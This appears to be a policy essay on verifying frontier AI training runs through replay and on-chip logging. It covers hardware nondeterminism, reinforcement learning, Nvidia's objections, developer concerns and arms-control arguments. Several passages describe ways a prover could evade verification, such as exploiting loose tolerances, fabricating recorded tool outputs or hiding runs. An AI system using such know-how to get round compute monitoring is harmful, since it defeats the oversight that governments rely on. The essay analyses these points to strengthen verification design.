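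Software updates can change results even when the developer's code stays the same. If a program comes without finished machine code, the chip's driver produces it when the program loads, so a driver update can alter the arithmetic. Cankaya measured differences of 1–5% in a model's internal values after major library updates, although minor firmware differences had no effect. An auditing environment would therefore need the same software versions the prover used, including closed-source ones, for as long as the verifier might want to revisit old records.

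Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, counted 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code behind 48 open-source projects that AI developers typically combine. The count includes programs for collecting data and serving users, so only part of it affects the arithmetic of training, but anyone repeating a run would have to identify that part.

The same problem recurs across the cluster. In each step, thousands of chips calculate gradients for different examples and then add them together. They usually pass partial sums around a ring or up a tree, so the order of addition depends on how many chips take part and how the network connects them. For some gradients, DeepSeek instead sends the separate values to one chip, which adds them in 32-bit precision. The purpose is accuracy, but this method would also make it easier to add the values in the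 same order every time.

### Why one varying part is enough

Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 routines in a training step repeat exactly and one does not. A single weight may then differ in its last bit, which completely changes the hash of the training state. In the next step, the changed weight affects the predictions and therefore the gradient, which changes every weight that depends on it. The difference can also grow suddenly when the program chooses between discrete options. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a tiny change in a score can send a token to a different sub-network. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which two runs with the same configuration, separated only by effects this small, produced meaningfully different models.

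However, each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint, so only the differences that build up within one segment matter, and these may stay small. Su and colleagues found that the gradients of honest runs on different chips usually differed most early in training, so a tolerance measured in a short early run remained valid later.

Their results come from adapting existing models, and they warn that a longer segment may need a looser tolerance to avoid rejecting honest work. A looser tolerance makes cheating easier, and attacks on the original proof-of-learning check exploited this weakness. The engineers' objection therefore leaves a verifier with three unattractive choices: make the prover save its state very often, accept a looser check, or require everything to be repeated exactly.

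### Interruptions and repairs in a long run

A laboratory test usually runs one program on one set of chips from start to finish, but a frontier run lasts for months on thousands of chips, some of which will break. After a failure, engineers usually stop the run, load the last checkpoint and continue, either with replacements or with fewer chips.

Restarting a training run with fewer chips can change its gradient sums. Suppose four workers share eight examples, with worker 1 taking examples 1 and 5, worker 2 taking 2 and 6, and so on. After a failure, the run restarts with two workers, which take four examples each. Each worker adds up its own gradients before combining them with the others', so the gradients are now added in different groups, and the total may round differently.

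Donaghy and colleagues point out that conventional data-loading software also batches examples in a different order when the number of workers changes. They avoided this by defining a single data sequence that does not depend on the cluster. Their checkpoints also record how much of each source the run has used, the state of the random number generator and any text left over from the last batch. An honest developer who had saved only the weights and optimizer values might be unable to say which examples came next.

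Restarts also leave extra records. If a run fails 80 steps after its last checkpoint, the chips compute those 80 steps again. Under Shavit's scheme, some chips may already have logged hashes during the first attempt. The prover would have to declare that attempt too, or those hashes would look like traces of a hidden run. The same applies when engineers see the error rise sharply, go back several thousand steps and continue with a lower learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller. Engineers may also drop bad data or replace a slow routine partway through. Verification allows all of this, but the declaration has to describe the run as it happened, including abandoned attempts, and the auditing environment must be able to reproduce each version of the software.

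Silent hardware errors are harder to deal with because better records do not help. A defective chip can return a wrong number without reporting a fault, or a stray particle can flip a bit in memory. Training often continues, and the error becomes part of the next checkpoint. When a working chip replays the segment, even one of the prover's own, it computes the right answer, which does not match the record. Cankaya lists a bit flipped by a cosmic ray among the innocent causes of a mismatch. DeepSeek sees deterministic training as a way to find hardware faults, since an unexpected difference between two runs then points to one. Developers therefore have their own reason to want repeatable training, but it does not repair a faulty segment already in the record.

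### Reinforcement learning

The problems described so far apply to training on a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own scored attempts, so a prover cannot commit to the data before training begins. Shavit left this case open for that reason.

Developers usually run two separate programs for reinforcement learning. An inference program generates the model's attempts quickly, and a training program later calculates the probability the model assigned to each token so that it can adjust those probabilities. Many methods weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the model's weights have not changed, the ratio should be exactly 1. But if the inference program calculated a probability of 0.300 and the training program calculates 0.303, the ratio is 1.01, and the update is computed as if the model had changed.

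Engineers have been trying to fix this because it harms training, whether or not anyone wants to verify the run. *Detent* (2026) reports that several projects have made the two programs produce identical bits, including one by the AI company Thinking Machines. That team later made a whole reinforcement-learning process reproducible with the help of a project called slime, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Yang and colleagues describe a cruder remedy, which switches the whole process to a number format with finer rounding but a narrower range.

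Small differences also have larger effects when a model writes long answers. Suppose rounding changes the choice of one token in 10,000. An answer of 10,000 tokens then has a 63% chance of containing at least one changed token, and the rest of the answer continues from different text. In the tests for *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, two ways of generating text that should have been mathematically equivalent produced the same output in only 20 of 32 cases.

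A verifier can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer to the model one token at a time, instead of generating a new answer, and comparing the probabilities at each position. A difference at one position then does not change the tokens that follow. Cankaya used this approach to compare inference on different systems. Generating answers is inference, so a verifier could check this part of a reinforcement-learning run with the inference audits, which take relatively little compute.

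But the verifier would need more information to replay reinforcement learning than to replay ordinary inference. Cankaya says a prover should record the chip model, the exact weights, the way the work is split across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each pass through the model. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment in ordinary inference, but in reinforcement learning the weights change too. Some developers let one group of chips generate answers continuously while another group updates the weights. Chips in the first group may be using different versions of the model at any moment, and the second group may use the answers in the order they arrive. A slow network connection could change which version produces each answer and the order in which the answers are used, so the verifier would need to know both to replay a step.

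Deterministic software cannot guarantee that a training run will repeat if the model uses outside tools. A model in training may run code, search the web or call another company's model, then continue its answer from the result. A verifier could rerun a calculator or a set of software tests in a saved copy of the environment. It cannot repeat last month's web search, since the pages may have changed or disappeared, and human raters asked to score the same answer again may not give the same score. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the same difficulty in collecting ordinary training data, because the content of outside sources can change without notice.

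The practical solution is for the prover to record what the tools returned and treat it as training data. The prover could commit to each batch of answers, tool outputs and scores as it arrives, and a replay could then check that the declared update follows from them. The replay could not check whether a website really returned the recorded page or whether raters really gave the recorded score, so a prover could invent results to steer the model and the segment would still replay perfectly. An independent record of traffic entering the data centre could confirm some of the outputs, but a successful replay still proves less for reinforcement learning than for training on a fixed set of text.

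### The exchange over Cankaya's proposal

Engineers rarely make this objection in formal papers, and the clearest version appeared in 2026 in the online comments on Cankaya's system overview. A commenter argued that exact replay requires every part of the software, from the mathematical libraries and compilers to the data pipeline, to behave deterministically at once. Any software update could break this, so a developer would have to freeze its software or keep retesting it indefinitely. The commenter wrote that making one model's inference repeatable was a proof of concept, but that requiring the same of every training run across a fleet would be "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare".

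Cankaya replied that inference is already normally deterministic, in the sense that the same inputs give the same bits under fixed conditions, though not necessarily across software versions. Anyone could test this by running a model repeatedly. The verifier would need to know the order of addition, but in his experience with cuBLAS this required disclosing almost no trade secrets. He also cited DeepSeek's work as a sign that developers have reason to move towards determinism, because it makes training more stable.

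The commenter then conceded that verifying inference was "less of a burden than I thought". But the commenter maintained that training was harder, because its software is not deterministic by default and each step depends on the one before, so the verifier cannot save compute by checking only a small sample. Cankaya had already told another reader that verifying inference and verifying training were "different beasts". He suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification was ready.

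The commenter overstated one point, since a verifier can sample training steps, though this takes much more computation than sampling inference. Newer work also weakens the claim that training is too complicated to repeat. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay of all 2,100 steps tested while adapting models of 7 to 14 billion weights, with steps taking 9–11% longer. Donaghy and colleagues achieved exact replay for the initial training of a much smaller model. Neither test involved thousands of chips or months of restarts and manual changes, which are the conditions where the engineers' objection is strongest.

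DeepSeek's example is also less conclusive than it looks. DeepSeek wants its software to give the same result each time on its own machines because this helps its engineers find bugs. A verifier may need to reproduce the result much later, in another room, and possibly on different chips. For this reason, Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism on one machine from reproducibility across machines. Determinism would be enough if the verifier used the same model of chip as the prover and archived the prover's software.

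### The burden on honest users

The same commenter objected on economic grounds that exactly repeatable software may run more slowly, which would affect everyone who uses monitored chips, including those who comply. If it takes 10% longer, an honest developer's 100-day run takes 110 days. A cheater's declared work would slow by the same proportion, but a hidden run elsewhere would not. Developers would then have a reason to move serious work to chips outside the agreement, where they could keep their usual tools. If many honest users moved, a secret training run would be harder to pick out among them.

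The strength of this argument depends on the size of the slowdown and on how much unmonitored capacity exists. Developers may not think it worth moving to avoid a small slowdown, particularly if they want repeatable training anyway. If an agreement covered nearly all advanced chips, as *Plan A* envisions, a frontier run would need too many chips to move easily to the remainder. Smaller projects, including university research and the adaptation of existing models, could move. An agreement could exempt them from replay, but it would then need another way to make sure that the exempt chips were not contributing to a larger run.

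## The chipmakers' and developers' case against logging on the chip

Even if engineers made training perfectly repeatable, the verifier would still need a record that the prover cannot alter. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware keep this record. Chipmakers would have to build this function, and developers would have to run their most valuable work on chips that contain it.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has argued publicly against controls built into chips, but its objections were to locating chips and switching them off, not to recording training. AI developers' public statements relate to logging only indirectly, and most of the objections attributed to developers come from other people.

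### The H20 dispute and Nvidia's answer

The dispute grew out of chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers evade the rules by legally importing chips into a third country such as Malaysia, often through a shell company, then relabeling them and shipping them on. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips. In May 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for location checks on exported AI chips but did not specify a method.

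On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company was about to resume selling there after Washington lifted a ban. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden ways for outsiders to track the chips or turn them off. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' call for tracking and claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reported that the regulator had pointed to measures proposed in the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill.

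The following week Nvidia published a denial in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also urged American policymakers not to require such features. It argued that anyone who found a deliberate weakness could exploit it, which would make it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and that foreign buyers would lose trust in American technology. It also said that a control wired into every chip would be a single point of failure that users could not remove.

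Nvidia cited the example of the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government keep a way to decrypt them. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and users lost confidence. Nvidia also rejected a comparison with smartphone features that locate or wipe a lost phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls those features and can choose not to use them.

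### From optional software to a requirement

Nvidia has since accepted a form of tracking. In December 2025 it announced an opt-in monitoring service that customers would install themselves. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, runs a small program on the customer's servers that collects readings such as power use and temperature. Nvidia lists inventory and integrity checks among the service's main functions.

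On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, lets them confirm the identity and location of their chips when the US Commerce Department audits them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties it would impose.

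The change came under heavy pressure from Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and by November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

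Eastland says the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the department would study further safeguards against misuse and theft. That study could lead to a rule that goes beyond location, but neither the tracking nor the reporting requirement would make a chip record what it computes.

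Eastland also recalls that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia now requires tracking software itself, which is a reason for some scepticism when a chipmaker claims that something cannot be done. But logging is harder to build than tracking, so this example is only weak evidence about whether logging is feasible.

### What the chips can already prove

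Data-centre chips already ship with a security function called attestation. The maker gives each chip a secret cryptographic key. When a server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key, usually together with a measurement of its firmware. The server can then check that the chip is genuine and running approved firmware. According to a summary on daily.dev, Fleet Intelligence supports this check on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

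Attestation can also help locate a chip, using a method that Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described to Transformer. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass as one in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, because its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. Researchers have demonstrated the technique with Nvidia's H100.

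Logging for replay would have to do something different, namely read the model's weights in the middle of a computation.

| | Attestation | Fleet Intelligence | Logging for replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Chip and firmware | Program on the customer's server | Firmware |
| What it reads | The chip's key and firmware measurements | Power, temperature, health, configuration and attestation results | Weights in the chip's memory during training |
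| What it sends or stores | A signed message | Readings, sent to a cloud service that Nvidia runs | A hash, plus a copy of the weights that stays with the prover |
| What an auditor learns | Whether the chip and its firmware are genuine | Which chips the customer has and where | Whether the chip held the weights that a declared run would produce |

World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* stresses that Fleet Intelligence is neither a GPS unit inside the chip nor a remote off switch. The product is therefore consistent with Nvidia's objection to hardware controls, but it weakens the company's comparison with smartphones because the affected neoclouds can no longer choose whether to install it.

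Attestation would still be useful for logging. An inspector has to know that the approved firmware wrote a log, and a signed firmware measurement can show that. Chipmakers would be adding a recording function to a chain of trust they already maintain.

### Nvidia's arguments applied to logging

Whether logging would create a security hole depends on the design. In Shavit's basic version, the log holds only hashes and an inspector reads it in person, so it gives hackers no remote channel. With the Clipper Chip, by contrast, the government would have held keys that could decrypt users' messages.

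Shavit's alternative, in which the chip stops until a trusted server acknowledges each hash, is more vulnerable because an attacker, a hostile verifier or a broken cable could stop a training run by cutting off the acknowledgements. A chipmaker could fairly call that a kill switch. To win chipmakers' support, an agreement would have to leave out this version, and it would then depend on inspectors visiting the chips.

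The basic design still carries some risk, because firmware that can copy a model's weights is an attractive target and a bug might leave the copy where an intruder could reach it. Nvidia calls for internal testing and independent validation of product security, and the logging code could go through both. Independent validation matters more here than usual, because a state would be trusting code signed by a company from a rival state.

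The H20 dispute is the best evidence for Nvidia's argument about foreign customers. A foreign government questioned the chip because of a bill that Congress had not passed, although Nvidia said the chip contained no such function. However, the Chinese regulator had other grounds for suspicion, since the US Commerce Secretary had just explained the return of the H20 by saying that he wanted China to remain "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz. The summons also came from a government, so it does not show what ordinary buyers would have done.

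Under an international agreement, unlike now, the buyer's own government would have accepted the logging. China objected to a function that would serve only the United States. It might accept one that also let Chinese inspectors check American data centres, though it would still have to trust Nvidia's firmware.

Nvidia also now has fewer Chinese sales to lose. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. The commercial risk lies mainly in other countries. Nvidia's argument will gain support if neoclouds there switch suppliers because of the Fleet Intelligence requirement. If they stay, the argument will look weaker as an objection to tracking, but buyers might still object more strongly to a function that reads their models.

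Limiting the logging function to chips sold for large data centres would partly address Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure. Nvidia's statement lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar, cars and game consoles among the products that contain its chips, but a treaty on frontier training would not need logs from these. A flaw could still affect every data-centre chip with the function at once, in every country.

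The same is true of the firmware these chips already run, which is identical across a product line. The company can replace firmware, whereas the hardwired flaw Nvidia warns about would be permanent. But an update might disable or alter the logging, so the verifier would have to approve each update before it was installed. If approving a security fix took a month, every chip would run for that month with a flaw the maker knew how to fix. An agreement would need an emergency procedure that allowed security fixes quickly without giving the prover a way to switch off the log.

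### What developers have said and what others say for them

Developers' own statements concern the pace of AI development and competition between states. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow its improvement of AI models. He also wrote that leaving the technology unbuilt could put AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a documented reason for an American developer to worry about helping a rival state, but he was not writing about logging.

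The more specific objections come largely from people who design verification schemes. Shavit, for example, assumes that a prover would want the secrecy his trusted cluster protects. The objections are plausible, but a negotiator should not treat them as positions that developers have announced.

The first objection concerns the training recipe, meaning the settings, the mix of data and the order in which the model sees it. Weights may fill terabytes, but the settings that took a developer years of experiments to find might fit in a few pages, so a single leaked file could save a competitor much of that work. Some developers guard their methods less closely than others, and DeepSeek has published details of how it trains. But a company that publishes chooses what to release and when, while an audit would cover runs it has not announced.

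Logging by itself exposes little of the recipe, and the replay exposes more. However, an inspector who can list the likely recipes can hash each one and see which matches the commitment. Ten settings with ten plausible values each give ten billion combinations, which a single graphics chip could test within minutes. The prover can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until the audit.

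Replays could also breach contracts with customers. A cloud company may own the chips but not the models its customers train on them, and it may have promised to keep their data confidential. A hash of the weights would not break that promise, but a replay needs the customer's data. The company could exempt small jobs or write audits into new contracts. For existing contracts, it would probably need a law that permits the disclosure.

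Another objection concerns who would read the records. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, wrote that coordination seems to need only the United States and China to begin with. Under such an agreement, the inspector at an American developer's data centre could be Chinese. The Chinese regulator's complaint about the H20 reflects the same concern, since each state fears a function in its computers that serves its rival.

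A developer might also worry about its own government. Fortune (2026) reported that in the two months before late July 2026, the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own. A log created for a treaty would give domestic officials more to examine unless the agreement restricted its use.

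Logging could also slow training, even if it is rare on each chip. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips and each is recorded once every ten days on average, as in Shavit's figures. A chip is then recorded somewhere in the cluster about every 8.6 seconds. If each recording pauses its chip for half a second, and the other chips have to wait, the run loses about 6% of its time. Recording a tenth as often would cut the loss to 0.6%, but only 26% of the chips would have a log entry after 30 days, instead of 95%, so the verifier would need nearly four times as many inspections. The chip could instead make a quick copy in its own memory and hash it while training continues, if the developer could spare the memory.

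### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

The main evidence that developers might cooperate is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of leading AI companies published in July 2026. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this research.

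Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes OpenAI's hope to contribute to government-led work on such tools, and Anthropic's statement that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. By then the letter had 1,224 signatures. Mowshowitz also reproduces an earlier count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had signed.

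The letter does not commit anyone to logging, and it mentions neither chips nor verification. It asks the government to act but does not promise that any company will. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a pause either. Fortune found its wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz thinks this was deliberate, so that people who agree on the need to prepare but not on what to do could sign.

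Some signatories went further in individual statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start building the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination", along with more domestic openness about frontier training. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would begin designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Replay could be one such mechanism, but neither mentioned it. The letter is therefore good evidence that senior people at these companies want verification tools, but weak evidence that they would accept a recording function in their own chips.

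### What would bring them to agree

Nvidia's statement suggests most of the terms a chipmaker would want. The logging function would be public, open to independent testing, and unable to stop a chip or send data out by itself. It would apply only to large data centres. Every maker of comparable chips would have to include it, or buyers could avoid it by switching suppliers. The parties would also have to settle who pays for the design work and who is liable if the function leaks a customer's model. New chips take years to design, which limits how soon even a willing company could deliver.

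Verifiers cannot accept Nvidia's condition that users control such features, because a log that the prover can turn off is useless to them. A legal requirement might make the company accept logging even if persuasion would not. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort that kept a different export bill, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence package. A year later, facing hostile hearings, it said it had confidence in Congress to set limits and made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers. Governments could also avoid the argument with chipmakers by recording traffic with devices outside the chip, if those devices can capture enough.

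Developers would need different assurances. The replay would have to take place on their premises and release only a verdict, and the agreement would have to bar governments from using the records for anything else. Developers would need legal cover for customer contracts and probably for competition law, since Geoff Penington of OpenAI expects a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust problems. They would also want their rivals to face the same checks. Fist, Khan and colleagues' response to the letter, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, similarly rejects measures that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and recommends developing verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

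Developers might more readily accept a less intrusive arrangement first. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research to make its models more capable and 19% for serving customers. Disclosing these percentages would reveal nothing about the training recipe. The auditor would still need to tell one kind of work from another, perhaps by replaying a few samples. A developer that admitted an independent auditor might still refuse to admit inspectors from a rival state.

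## The arms-control case that evidence does not create trust

Even if engineers could repeat every training step exactly and chipmakers agreed to log it, the American and Chinese governments would still have to decide whether to let a rival examine their most advanced data centres, and how much doubt to tolerate afterwards. Arms-control specialists argue that better replay would not settle either question. Governments have often rejected inspections that would reveal too much to an adversary, and they can disagree about how much evidence is enough even when they accept the same technical facts.

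Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, applies this argument to AI. His test case is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and to let a joint secretariat monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have warning of what the other was doing. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but one that rivals might plausibly want.

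### Access that reassures also exposes

Daley starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is so rare. They argue that a state will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same, but the access a rival needs to check may also reveal weak points it could exploit in a later crisis or war. This problem is greatest when satellites and spies cannot verify compliance and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

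An example with invented scores shows how this can block an agreement that both sides want. Two rival states each score 3 if both keep to an agreement and 1 if both race. A state that secretly cheats while the other holds back scores 5, but if the other side catches it, the race resumes and both score 1. If the chance of detection is d, a cheater scores 5 − 4d on average, so keeping to the agreement scores higher only when d is above 50%. Verification also lowers each state's score by c, because its rival learns things it could use. Each state then scores 3 − c under the agreement, which is better than racing only if c is below 2.

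| Access | Chance of detection (d) | Loss from exposure (c) | Does honesty beat cheating? | Does the agreement beat racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% | 0.5 | No (3 against 3.8) | Yes (2.5 against 1) |
| Intrusive | 80% | 2.5 | Yes (3 against 1.8) | No (0.5 against 1) |
| Intrusive but shielded | 60% | 1 | Yes (3 against 2.6) | Yes (2 against 1) |

The comparison with cheating leaves out c because a cheater bears it too. Light and intrusive access both fail here, even though both states would rather hold back than race. Replay is meant to achieve the bottom row, where the verifier has a good chance of detecting a false declaration but only a verdict leaves the auditing environment.

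No form of verification helps if one state expects to win the race. If that state values racing at 4, it has no reason to sign, however cheap and reliable the checks are. Daley therefore assumes a shared interest in warning and does not claim that verification could create one. He thinks this interest exists if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the harm of being surprised and having to catch up in an emergency would outweigh the value of secrecy. If a large lead could be decisive, the country behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader would not. A larger prize would also make cheating harder to deter. Some Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and Daley doubts that a race for a monopoly offers a comparable basis.

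### Missile silos, fermenters and AI clusters

The severity of the conflict depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley also uses, ask how easily an outsider can tell permitted use from forbidden use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. Missiles in silos are largely separate from civilian industry and easy to identify, because a silo is large, stays in one place, looks like little else and is visible to a satellite. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts, because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification regime. Daley does not blame the technology alone, since negotiators also fought over commercial confidentiality, defence research and export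 controls.

A frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips, a lot of power and cooling, and parts from a concentrated supply chain, so it is fairly easy to find. But the cluster running it may also serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. To check whether a run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work.

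Replay would mainly help inspectors tell one use from another, since it lets them check what a computation was. It would do little about civilian and secret work being mixed in the same buildings. A government could reduce this mixing by separating the two, but doing so would reveal to its rival which sites it considers sensitive, and it would have to ask the rival to trust that no forbidden training took place there.

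### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed some on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, but Daley treats the two numbers as the heart of the episode. Each number was a government's judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, not a technical expert's figure, and both governments knew that inspections were also opportunities for espionage. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

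Negotiators could have the same argument about replay, because the right number of samples depends on how much hidden training a government will tolerate. In the earlier example of a 100,000-step run with a checkpoint at every step, 300 samples, or 0.3% of the run, are enough to bound hidden training at 1%. A government that wanted a bound of 0.01% would need about 30,000 samples, or 30% of the run. A state worried about espionage could insist on 300 samples while a treaty's opponents demanded 30,000, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

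Daley takes a second example from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity, but how much this would help a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the test would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard the muffling would be and what would follow if it failed. Daley expects similar tactics over AI, with critics presenting each imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable. Unanswered engineering questions about replay would leave room for these tactics. For instance, nobody has measured how much overhead imitating another chip's rounding would add to training, so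 either side could assume the figure it preferred.

The objection has limits, because technical evidence narrows the range of positions a government can defend. Daley acknowledges that instruments have detection limits, that evasion has drawbacks and that testers can measure false-alarm rates. Better replay experiments would therefore reduce the dispute but not end it.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

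Daley's main claim is that these problems reinforce each other, so that progress on one can worsen another. A state that fears exposure restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival can use AI to get more out of the remaining data, but the same tools also let it infer more about matters outside the agreement. The inspected state then assumes the worst about what any access will reveal. Meanwhile, domestic opponents in the rival state cite the remaining uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and increases the fear of exposure again.

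Replay could start this cycle even if the verifier never saw any weights or data. A stream of daily commitments would show when a developer starts a large run, when it stops and how often it restarts. Daley warns that even summary reports of compliance could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst could combine these clues with power use, satellite images and job advertisements to estimate when the next model would be ready. The verifier can also keep these records, so the inspected state has to consider what better AI systems might infer from them years later. Using the invented scores above, suppose a new analytical tool raises the chance of detection from 60% to 80% but also raises the loss from exposure from 1 to 2.2. The agreement would then be worth 0.8, less than racing, so both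 states would refuse a deal that was previously workable.

This is an argument about incentives, and Daley has no case in which AI monitoring produced such a cycle. The outcome depends on whether better detection also exposes more of the inspected state's information. Designers can sometimes improve detection without exposing more, and replay in an isolated room is an attempt to do so. Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, under which the inspected state should be able to check for itself what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed, instead of relying on the inspectors' promise to ignore unrelated information. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that a whole regime could meet this standard against a hostile state. Whether one could depends partly on engineering, such as Cankaya's design for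 the auditing environment.

Daley also wants researchers to test doubts about an agreement systematically, using threat models the parties agree on beforehand and having others replicate the results. Demands for more access would then have to rest on tested evidence. A precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is advancing too quickly for a process that long, so he proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting as parallel national exercises.

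If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained the model and copied it, they are too late to give warning. This favours auditing during training over sampling old records, although the threat of a later audit may still deter developers. A further problem is what a failed check would prove and who would decide.

### The reply that verifiability opens negotiations

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises. They argue that without verification, states may be unable to get agreements they would otherwise want, much as two players in a prisoner's dilemma end up worse off because neither can rely on the other. Better verification would therefore make more agreements possible. Their example is the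 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible.

One successful treaty is not enough to establish how much the new verification methods contributed, because relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving at the time. Missiles are also easier to tell from civilian goods than one computation is from another. Still, verifiability seems to affect current decisions. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause as well. A method that could verify whether China had paused would remove one of his reasons for hesitating, though perhaps not the others.

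Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can split training among many sites with little loss, better algorithms will quickly make a given amount of computation more powerful, militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. Even so, they judge that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, though not today. Their scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly checked data centre for confidential computations, which would serve much the same purpose as replay's auditing environment. They expect that states could verify limits on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years.

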